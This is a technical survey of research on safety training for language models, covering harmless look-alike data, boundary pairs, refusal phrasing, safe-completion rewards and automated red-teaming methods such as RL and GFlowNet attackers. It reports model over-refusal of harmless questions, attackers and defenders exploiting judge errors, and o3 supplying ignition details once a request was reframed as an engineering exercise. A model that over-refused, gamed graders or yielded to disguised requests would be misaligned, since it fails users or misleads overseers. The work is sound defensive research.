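Ordinary harmless data rarely has much in common with harmful requests. Training a model to answer a request for a pasta recipe, for example, does little to stop it from refusing a question about how banks detect fraud. Harmless look-alikes do more because each shares some feature with the harmful examples, though which feature varies.

| Shared feature | Example of a harmless look-alike | Crude rule it contradicts |
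|---|---|---|
| Trigger words | How do I shoot a portrait in low light? | Refuse anything that mentions shooting |
| Topic | How do banks spot a forged cheque? | Refuse anything about fraud |
| Adversarial form | A long role-play that ends by asking how photosynthesis works | Refuse elaborate role-play |
| Topic and most details (a boundary pair) | What did this law change? (The harmful half asks for propaganda about the same law.) | Refuse anything about that law |

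### A boundary inside one topic

Boundary pairs matter most when a developer's policy forbids only part of a topic. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used political persuasion as a test case. Their policy might suit a civics tutor, which should answer factual questions about an election but decline to write propaganda about it. A general assistant might reasonably do both, so "harmful" here means only what this policy forbids.

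López-Ávila and colleagues generated about 40,000 requests for political manipulation, varying the subject, the persona of the person asking and the length. They gave each request to Qwen3-8B with an added instruction to refuse, and kept the response as a training target only if the classifier WildGuard confirmed that it was a refusal. On the first try, the model failed to refuse 8,009 prompts (19.88%). Dropping those prompts would remove the requests the model is least likely to refuse, which are probably the ones it most needs to be trained on. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced the failures to 79 prompts (0.20%). They do not claim that the recovered prompts made the final model better.

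The same problem can affect harmless examples. Gupta and colleagues sampled four answers to each harmless jailbreak-style request and dropped the request if the model refused all four times. Llama 3 8B refused 17.5% of the time on average. If its refusals had been spread evenly over the prompts, it would have refused all four times on about one prompt in a thousand, but it did so on 9%. The procedure therefore removed the look-alikes that the model refused most consistently.

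Training Qwen3-8B on the refusals alone, using the set with repeated attempts, had a much wider effect than the policy called for:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation requests refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses, average of three general tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 2% | 74% |

Every training prompt was about politics, and nothing in the data contradicted the rule "refuse everything". The model began to refuse harmless questions about other subjects too.

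To make boundary pairs, López-Ávila and colleagues had a model turn each harmful prompt into two new prompts about the same event or institution. The harmless one asks for facts, history or explanation, and the harmful one asks for persuasion, propaganda or incitement. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. The target was for 40% of the harmful prompts to be clear-cut, 40% borderline and the rest mixed.

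They added 4,986 harmless halves to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 pairs made from a separate set of prompts. Wrong refusals of the harmless halves fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, so the model answered 443 more of them. Correct refusals of the harmful halves also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, so it answered 64 more of those. The discrimination index d′ rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so the model became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just readier to answer everything. The difficult harmful examples that Gupta and colleagues selected brought no such improvement.

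The same generator produced the test pairs and the training pairs, so both sets may share its patterns. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction. If most pairs are like this, a model could do well on the test by distinguishing questions from instructions.

### Different look-alikes correct different errors

López-Ávila and colleagues tried two other kinds of harmless data. The first was about 5,000 general harmless requests from SafeChain, a public safety collection. The second, FakeHarm, has 11,955 prompts that use dangerous-sounding language innocently, such as questions about liquidating assets or morphine in a chemistry course. It covers 18 types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and satire.

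The table shows results for three training mixes late in training, averaged over two runs. The mix without harmless data used the refusals from repeated attempts, and the other two used only first-try refusals.

| Harmless data in the mix | XSTest questions refused | Harmless halves refused | Harmful halves refused | Unsafe responses, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 63.6% | 95.6% | 0.2% |
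| General requests, the model's own answers | 3.0% | 31.0% | 89.8% | 20.6% |
| General requests, borrowed answers, plus boundary data | 9.0% | 1.8% | 87.4% | 19.0% |

General harmless data nearly eliminated refusals on XSTest but left the model refusing almost a third of harmless political questions. Boundary data corrected those refusals but did little elsewhere. In a closer comparison, adding boundary data to an otherwise identical mix cut wrong refusals on the pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, while over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The same pattern appeared in a second model, a 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where wrong refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%.

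The last column of the table shows that training on political refusals seemed to make the model safe on every subject, but most of that safety disappeared once the training data included harmless requests. The untrained model's rate was 26%, so the apparent transfer was mostly blanket refusal.

Several of these comparisons were not matched:

- The rise from 2% to 74% on XSTest came from a different mix than the fall from 32.94% to 4.16% on the pairs, so boundary pairs did not bring the 74% down.
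- The sets of refusals differed in size, from about 32,000 to 40,000, and did not contain all the same prompts.
- FakeHarm did better than general harmless data with borrowed answers, but it was more than twice as large.
- Most results come from one training run. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three mixes with a different random seed, XSTest over-refusal changed by up to 8 points.

The effect of boundary data is far larger than that variation.

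### FalseReject as training data

Zhang and colleagues built FalseReject's look-alikes around ambiguous requests on 44 sensitive subjects. Each answer follows a fixed plan. It identifies the safe and unsafe readings of the request, responds to the safe one in detail, explains the risks of the unsafe one, and ends with a short summary.

FalseReject tests its training set by fine-tuning five pretrained models with no earlier safety training. Each learned from 12,000 general examples, either alone or with 1,300 from FalseReject. The general examples came from Tulu 3, a broad instruction collection, or OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning traces. The table gives Llama 3 8B's useful safety rate, which credits partial answers that avoid anything harmful.

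| Training data | OR-Bench hard subset | FalseReject test | SorryBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 44.6% | 57.4% | 94.7% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 64.7% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| OpenThoughts | 98.3% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

When used with Tulu 3, FalseReject reduced over-refusal without lowering safety. The gain on OR-Bench was about half the gain on FalseReject's own test, whose prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

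The OpenThoughts result is more surprising. The model trained on reasoning traces alone answered most harmful requests, and including 1,300 *harmless* prompts in training largely corrected this. The improvement must have come from the answers paired with those prompts, since they show the model how to look for an unsafe reading of a request and withhold the information that would help someone who meant it that way.

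However, the useful safety rate favors this style of answer because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. A model that gave the same two-sided reply to every request would score 100% in every column, even if it couldn't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and FalseReject's answers train models to give just that kind of reply. The results are good evidence that the models learned a safe way to respond, but weaker evidence that they learned to make that distinction.

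### How many harmless examples

Developers have used very different proportions. FalseReject used about nine general examples for each look-alike, following an earlier paper. To keep the model from refusing everything, Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in reinforcement learning, and a tenth of the harmless prompts were look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues also mixed harmful and harmless prompts one to one. López-Ávila and colleagues used mixes ranging from more than six harmful examples per harmless one to fewer than two.

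A short calculation shows what the ratio does. Suppose that a model sees only certain features of a request, and that training includes H harmful and B harmless examples. If the model fits the data exactly, then

log-odds of refusal = log(H/B) + log[ P(features | harmful) / P(features | harmless) ]

The ratio of harmful to harmless examples sets the log(H/B) term, which is the same for every request. Doubling the number of harmful examples adds 0.69 to the log-odds of refusal, which would move a borderline request from a 50% chance of refusal to 67%. The other term measures how well the features separate harmful from harmless requests. Changing the ratio therefore makes a model refuse more or less often but does not make it better at separating the two. Better examples can do that by improving the features the model relies on.

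The overall ratio of harmful to harmless examples can also be misleading. A training set might have 1,000 harmful requests, all in jailbreak style, and 9,000 harmless ones, of which only 50 are in that style. Harmful requests make up only 10% of the data, but a model that refused every jailbreak-style request would be correct on 1,000 of 1,050, or 95%. If 1,000 of the harmless requests were in that style, the model would be correct on 50% and would have to learn something other than style to do better. Developers should therefore compare the number of look-alikes with the number of harmful examples they resemble, separately for each kind.

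Experiments show that the proportion and quality of the examples both matter. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on school mathematics, which weakened their earlier safety training, and mixed in varying amounts of safety data to prevent this. Greater safety generally came with more refusals on XSTest. But when the safety data came from BeaverTails, a noisy collection, adding more of it made the models less safe. A small amount of data from Aegis, a better collection, helped a great deal, though adding more sometimes raised attack success again. The researchers suspect that the narrow range of selected examples led to overfitting.

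Comparisons of finished models also suggest that a model can be safe without being less helpful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong link among models from 2023 and 2024. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The models also differ in much more than their ratio of examples, so a developer who changes only the ratio should still expect a tradeoff.

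### The model's own answers or borrowed ones

A look-alike needs a proper answer, and which model writes that answer seems to matter. López-Ávila and colleagues compared two sets of answers to almost the same 5,000 general requests, one written by an outside model and the other by Qwen3-8B itself. WildGuard checked that none of Qwen3-8B's answers was a refusal. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the outside model's answers and 5.2% with Qwen3-8B's own. With a larger set of refusals, the figures were 25.2% and 4.4%. Qwen3-8B's own answers also led to a modest rise in unsafe responses.

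The comparison changed both the writer of the answers and the checking, so it does not show how much each mattered. The writer may have mattered more, because Qwen3-8B had written the answers for the boundary data from the start, and adding the WildGuard check to those answers made no significant difference.

The training method may explain the benefit. At each word of a harmless answer, López-Ávila and colleagues penalised the model for departing from the predictions it made before training, rather than training it to imitate the answer. This keeps the model's predictions stable over the text of that answer. If the model wrote the answer, this is text it would normally produce, whereas a borrowed answer may contain text it would rarely produce.

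The evidence on answers to harmful prompts is mixed. *DataRx* had each model rewrite a safety dataset's answers in its own words, then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks with 1% safety data. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over seven tasks.

| Safety data | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
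| Original answers | 59.2% | 7.5% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Answers in the model's own words | 21.5% | 12.2% | 35.4% | 20.7% |

Rewriting the answers helped with BeaverTails, where the originals did serious damage, but hurt with Aegis, where the originals were already useful. A model's own answers are thus no better than its judgement. Training on them may disturb the model less, but it can't teach the model to decline something it sees no reason to decline.

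### Refusing without the refusal phrase

Most refusals in training data open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by reasons. Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only how they built the responses to the harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. OKTest is another set of harmless look-alikes, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plain harmful requests.

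| Training response to harmful requests | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal phrase | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

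Removing the phrase nearly doubled the share of XSTest questions that the model answered. Reasons that named the requested action, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal", worked better than general remarks about "this kind of behavior". Safety declined slightly. On Mistral 7B, the most specific reasons raised compliance on the two tests of harmful requests, from 1% to 6% on one and from 0% to 8% on the other. On four sets of jailbreaks, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those that also learned the phrase.

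The main problem may be the use of a single refusal phrase rather than the word "sorry". When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal phrase with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of XSTest questions. When they used 15 different refusal phrases, it answered 55%. A fixed opening is an easy first step for the model to learn, and any word common in harmful requests can come to trigger it. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that shared wording accounted for much of the agreement among the gradients of refusals.

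In another experiment, they added the phrase only to responses to requests containing "shoot", about a fifth of the harmful examples. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% when no response had the phrase. Its answer rates for the other trigger words mostly did not change. When they used one of the other four words instead, the answer rate for that word fell by 6 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop was for "money", but the rate for "money" also fell by 18 points whichever other word had the phrase, and each test had only 50 questions.

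None of this training included look-alikes, so it is unclear how much the phrase would matter in a training set that had them. The training also started from models that had only been pretrained, and a chat model that already refuses with a stock phrase might respond differently.

### Grading the output

All these methods still require someone to decide in advance whether each prompt deserves an answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which judges the response instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response then earns the reward

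r = h · s

where h is its helpfulness and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal.

Suppose that someone asks a technical question with both legitimate and dangerous uses. With invented but plausible scores, the rewards might look like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
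|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A full answer to a harmless look-alike would also score 1.0 for safety and would earn the highest reward. The same formula covers harmful requests, look-alikes and everything between, so nobody has to label the prompt. The risk is grader errors instead of wrong labels. If the grader marked down harmless answers for containing alarming words, it would bring back over-refusal.

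Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completions and the other with refusals. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise, except for a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests about illegal acts. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

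Unsafe responses also became less harmful. On questions about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5's reasoning model could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the refusal-trained o3, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this gain is due to the scale, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

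Outside tests suggest that general guidance is not always a safe target answer. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each asking for help with one task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, and tested 20 models from several companies on them. When models answered the ambiguous prompts with general guidance, the answers were often still unsafe, because an answer can reveal a weak point or a mechanism without listing any steps. Responses that turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that task in detail were unsafe much less often. A developer who writes target answers by hand could follow that pattern, though the study compared finished models and did not test the effect of training on such answers.

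Safe completion was also rare when requests included images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found it in an average of 7.9% of responses from the GPT-5 family, the highest rate of any family tested. GPT-5-Nano reached 12.9% but was the least stable when the inputs changed slightly.

### Do look-alikes help people disguise harmful requests?

Influence between examples is mutual, so training a model to answer look-alikes should also make it somewhat readier to answer the harmful requests they resemble. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect can be large. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on harmless prompts that the models had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. They then scored responses to a set of harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.8, compared with 1.1 after training on ordinary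 harmless data and 4.6 after training on openly harmful data. The more strongly the model had initially refused the harmless prompts, the more harmful its responses became. A classifier found nothing harmful in the training data, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its models would not catch the problem by screening for harmful content.

Those training sets contained no harmful requests paired with refusals. They are the opposite of the harmful-only sets that make a model refuse nearly everything. Normal safety training includes both kinds of examples.

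When both are present, the loss of safety looks much smaller. Boundary data made Qwen3-8B answer 4 percentage points more of the harmful halves, but in the closely matched comparison its rate of unsafe responses on general tests only went from 18.5% to 18.2%. Xue and colleagues reduced wrong refusals with trigger-matched data, and the model still became much safer than before training. FalseReject's look-alikes increased safety, probably because their answers are written cautiously. The evidence on FakeHarm is unclear because *Safety for Whom?* reports in its text that FakeHarm reduced unsafe responses, but in a figure caption that it increased them.

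Harmful requests that look harmless are a harder problem. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3 refused a blunt request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, then supplied the same details when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise. Adding more harmless look-alikes can't correct this, because a legitimate user might write exactly the same words.

The best target answers for a boundary pair depend on how its two prompts differ. In the political pairs, the prompts call for different content, so a factual answer about a refugee policy gives a propagandist little of what they want. In other pairs, both prompts call for the same information and only the stated purpose differs. Training a model to answer one fully and refuse the other would teach it to rely on whatever purpose the user claims. For those pairs, the better target for both prompts is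 a partial answer that would be safe to give anyone.

Few experiments test this risk directly by disguising harmful requests in the same style as the look-alikes used in training. The comparison on WildJailbreak comes closest, and in it, adding the harmless half let slightly more real jailbreaks succeed. But those jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, and nobody had adapted them to the model's new training.

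## How counterexamples are generated and filtered

A fixed collection of jailbreaks becomes less useful once a developer has trained on it, because attackers can switch to styles it doesn't contain. Many developers therefore generate counterexamples in a cycle. They write prompts, keep the ones that pass a filter, train the model on them, and search the updated model for new failures. The table lists the usual steps, though some projects combine or skip steps.

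| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | The developer's aims and legal duties | Rules on what to decline and what to answer | The rules leave borderline requests undecided |
| List harms and their nearest legitimate uses | The policy | Narrow topics, each with a harmful and a harmless side | Nobody thinks of a harm, so no later step covers it |
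| Generate seeds | The list of topics | A few plain prompts per topic | The prompts sound unlike real users |
| Vary them | The seeds | The same requests in other wording, forms and languages | A variation appears on only one side and becomes a shortcut |
| Search for failures | The varied prompts and the current model | Prompts the model gets wrong | The search settles on one easy weakness |
| Judge | Prompts and responses | Labels | The judge makes the same mistake on every text of one kind |
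| Remove duplicates | Labelled prompts | A smaller, more varied set | Reworded copies survive, or one half of a boundary pair disappears |
| Attach answers | The remaining prompts | Training examples | A harmless prompt gets a refusal |
| Train | The examples and general data | An updated model | The model refuses too much |
| Search again | The updated model | New failures | The search repeats its old approach |

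### From a policy to matched prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes the early steps in detail. HaloGuard is an open safety classifier that reads requests before they reach a chatbot. Its developers used language models to generate most of its dataset of 1.26 million prompts from a written policy. The policy has 46 files, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary subjects such as programming and daily life. Together, the files cover 2,940 narrow topics.

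Each harmful topic comes with a list of surface cues, which are words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and a list of benign confusions, which are the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for the harm. For one topic within arson, the cues include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the confusions include fire investigation, forensic testing and fire science courses.

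The generating model uses both lists to write a boundary pair. In the arson pair, the harmful prompt asks for help starting a fire, while the harmless one might ask how investigators decide whether a fire was deliberate and what finding an accelerant proves. Both prompts contain "accelerant", so the word can't help a classifier tell them apart. Without the lists, a model asked for harmless prompts about violence could easily write ones that no classifier would flag.

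Every harmless half has one of nine purposes, such as law, history, journalism or forensics, and refers to real statutes, cases or agencies. An automated search found and corrected errors in about 3% of these references. If a harmful topic has no harmless counterpart, the program that assembles the dataset stops with an error.

Prompts written by a language model tend to be tidy, explicit and longer than requested, and a classifier could learn to recognise that style instead of harm. HaloGuard's developers therefore gave the generating model real prompts to imitate and lowered the requested lengths. They also varied both halves of a pair in the same ways, for example by adding role-play or changing the formatting.

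Both harmful and harmless prompts need to be translated. For an early version, developers translated only the harmful ones, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

Translating both halves reduced this problem but did not remove it. In a multilingual test, the smaller of the two released classifiers flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian and Nepali languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The report attributes this partly to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. But harmful prompts made up an even smaller share of the data for European languages and Hebrew, where the classifier flagged only 16.2% of harmless prompts, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

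The same classifier averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public tests, compared with 87.0 for the best other open classifier in the comparison. The report includes no test of a version trained without the matched pairs, so their contribution is unknown. Some of the real prompts the generator imitated came from the training portions of four of the seven test collections, which may have raised the classifier's score.

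### Searching for harmful prompts

The model will already handle many of the varied prompts correctly. To find its failures, developers use red-teaming, a search for inputs that make a model behave badly.

People can notice weaknesses that nobody listed in advance, but they are slow and expensive. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly competition in which anyone can submit attacks for four days, and the developers spend the next three days retraining the classifier on the successful ones. Contributors earn more for attacks that are effective and new. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no results from the competition yet.

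A method that needs less compute is to show a language model some known harmful prompts and ask for more. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four small chat models, which already responded safely to about 98% of the new prompts. After training on 1,024 of them, the models still responded unsafely to 49% to 83% of the prompts that stronger searches found, depending on the search.

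Stronger searches train the attacker, a language model that writes prompts. In reinforcement learning, the attacker sends a prompt x to the target model, and a judge scores the response. Training then maximises

average r(x) − β · KL(attacker ‖ reference)

where r(x) is the probability, according to the judge, that the response is harmful. The KL term measures how far the attacker has moved from an ordinary language model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty helps to keep the prompts readable.

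An attacker trained this way often finds one successful prompt and repeats it with small changes. A common remedy is a novelty reward, which changes the reward to

r(x) + λ · novelty(x)

where novelty is high if the prompt's embedding is far from those of earlier prompts, and λ sets how much novelty counts. The attacker can earn this reward by changing the wording without changing the subject. Yun and colleagues show examples from such an attacker that all concern weaknesses in computer networks.

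Quality-diversity search enforces variety directly. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, sets up a grid of topics and attack styles and searches for an effective prompt for each cell. A new prompt competes only with others in its cell, so successful prompts on one topic can't crowd out prompts on the rest. But the search can't find a topic or style that is missing from the grid. Its prompts also succeed less often because the language model that generates them isn't trained as an attacker.

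A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, tries to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(x) = R(x) / Z

R(x) is the reward, and Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a GFlowNet would choose them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. An attacker that only maximised reward would always choose the first. Training minimises

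[ log p(x) + log Z − log R(x) ]²

which is zero when the probability is right.

Even a perfect GFlowNet can produce a narrow set of prompts, because it samples individual prompts, rather than kinds of harm, in proportion to their reward. If there are 1,000 ways to word a question about finding someone's address and ten ways to word a question on another subject, all with the same reward, about 99% of the output will concern addresses. Yun and colleagues' examples from an ordinary GFlowNet are all about finding out where people live.

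GFlowNets are also hard to train. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the attacker has to estimate Z as it learns, and a poor estimate makes training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing two prompts at a time:

[ log p(x₁)/p(x₂) − log R(x₁)/R(x₂) ]²

Both probabilities contain the same Z, so it cancels. The method skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to prompts containing very improbable words, because the judge had been assigning moderate harm scores to gibberish.

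Kwon and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, with 1,024 prompts from each method. They grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted each group as one distinct attack.

| Search method | Prompts that succeeded | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating known prompts | 2.5% | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
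| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Much of the improvement came from correcting the reward. With the older GFlowNet objective, replacing the usual KL penalty with the filter for improbable words raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Comparing prompts in pairs raised it to 108, and skipping pairs with similar rewards raised it to 121. With neither the penalty nor the filter, attackers trained on either objective found no successful attacks because they learned to write gibberish.

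### Searching for harmless look-alikes

The search for over-refusal needs harmless prompts that a model or classifier wrongly treats as harmful. Li and colleagues, whose small LIS dataset competed with much larger ones, used a loop with four roles:

1. The generator rewrites a prompt from OR-Bench so that it looks riskier.
2. The guard, a safety classifier, checks the rewrite. If the guard doesn't flag it, the generator makes it look more harmful and tries again.
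3. If the guard flags the rewrite, the judge decides whether it is really harmful. If it is, the generator uses the judge's comments to make it harmless.
4. If the judge finds the rewrite harmless, the response writer answers the harmless parts. It avoids the risky parts or gives safe guidance on them.

Suppose the question about fire investigation enters this loop and the guard doesn't flag it. The generator might rewrite it as a reporter's request to explain why investigators believe a warehouse fire was deliberate, using the words "accelerant" and "ignition point". If the guard flags this version, the judge checks that the reporter wants an explanation of evidence. A version that asks how to avoid leaving evidence should go back to the generator.

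The response writer can then explain that investigators work out where the fire began, consider accidental causes and send debris to a laboratory, and that finding an accelerant proves little if people stored fuel in the building. The developer trains the model on this answer, along with a refusal of the harmful half of the original pair. If the next search shows that the model now answers questions about investigating fires but refuses similar ones about investigating poisonings, the developer adds the poisoning questions to the list of likely confusions.

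Li and colleagues' loop used Gemini 3.0 Flash to generate prompts, judge them and write the responses. If the model misclassified some harmful requests as harmless, it could generate a harmful prompt and then approve it. The loop also used a single guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, so the finished prompts reflect the requests that this classifier tends to flag.

A professional reviewer checked 200 of the prompts and found 91% suitable. The reviewer could reject a prompt for being harmful or for carrying no apparent risk, so the 9% rejection rate is not the rate of mislabelled prompts.

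Before training, developers usually remove prompts whose embeddings are too similar. The two prompts in a boundary pair are similar by design, so a strict threshold can delete one of them. The filter should therefore keep or remove both together. Pairs should also stay together when prompts are divided between training and testing, because otherwise a classifier could do well on a test prompt by having seen its counterpart in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps a seed, its matched prompt and all their variations and translations on the same side of the split.

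### Training and searching again

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternate between training an attacker and training a defender, the model under attack, so each faces an updated opponent. They mix harmless requests into the defender's training to stop it from refusing everything. They reward it for answering those requests helpfully and for responding safely to attacks.

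Yun and colleagues use the defender's training to make the attacker search more widely. After each round of attacks, they train the defender to refuse the successful prompts, so those prompts no longer earn a reward. They then return the attacker to its original state and clear its memory so that it doesn't start the next round biased toward its earlier attacks. After several rounds, they combine the successful prompts from every round. The variety of prompts levelled off after about five rounds, and the extra training added only 6% to the running time.

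Yun and colleagues tested whether training a model on one method's prompts protects it from another method's prompts. They trained each of four chat models on 1,024 prompts from a single method, then attacked it with prompts from every method. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four models and three runs.

| Defender trained on prompts from | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
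|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each defender resisted attacks from the method it was trained against, so testing a model only against that method is a poor measure of its safety. Only the defenders trained against Active Attacks also resisted the other methods. Prompts found by attacking the smallest model also helped defend larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

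The paper's headline claim of a more than 400-fold advantage comes from success rates of 31.28% and 0.07% on one of the four models. Because 0.07% is so small, a few lucky attacks would change the ratio greatly. Results also varied between runs. On Gemma 3 4B, the success rate of Active Attacks against the defender trained on GFlowNet prompts had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

Stable-GFlowNet produced a similar asymmetry. When Kwon and colleagues trained a model on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet, 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded. When they trained it on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts instead, 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks did. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 83% of the time against a model trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, perhaps because Rainbow Teaming's fixed grid did not cover many kinds of attack. Kwon and colleagues did not compare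 Stable-GFlowNet with Active Attacks, so it is unclear which is better.

In both experiments, the safety data paired attacks with refusals and included no harmless requests that resembled attacks. A defender that refused everything would therefore have matched the best results. Yun and colleagues checked that one trained model kept its scores on six general tests, but those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

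Repeated searching does not always widen the range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's prompts became less varied during training, and two existing remedies did not solve the problem. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured a similar loss. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 harmful requests and calculated

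diversity retained = Σ d(after training) / Σ d(before training)

where d is the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks on one request, and the sum runs over the requests.

By the end, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought the search was improving. In two of the runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before it fell, so an early check would have missed the later decline.

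Part of the fall is due to attacks getting longer, since the embeddings of longer attacks tend to be closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the final figures to 71%, 68% and 72%. The successful attacks also became more alike in strategy. The share using fictional or hypothetical framing rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the confidence intervals too optimistic. The experiment also didn't include a fixed defender for comparison, so it doesn't show that training the defender caused the loss of variety in attacks. Reinforcement learning alone may cause it, since Kwon and colleagues' attackers collapsed to three or four distinct attacks against a fixed model.

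The contrast with Active Attacks may come from how thoroughly each method trains the defender against old attacks. Yun and colleagues trained the defender on all the successful prompts so far and then reset the attacker. Tava used at most 64 successful attacks per round and kept training the attacker without resetting it. The attacker's success rate against the updated defender rose from about 4% to 40%, so training put little pressure on it to find different attacks. The measurements also differed, with Tava comparing attacks on the same request and Yun and colleagues looking mainly at how many kinds of harm the attacks covered.

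### How the judge shapes the final set

In all these searches, a judge decides whether a prompt succeeded, so the attacker learns to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target model's. The gibberish that Kwon and colleagues had to filter out is one example. Yun and colleagues' list of successful attacks includes an ordinary medical question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the judge put under "specialized advice". Their method would pair such a prompt with a refusal, which would train the model to over-refuse.

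The defender can exploit the judge too. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no reward to a defender that replies to an English request mostly in non-Latin script, because switching languages can easily confuse the judge.

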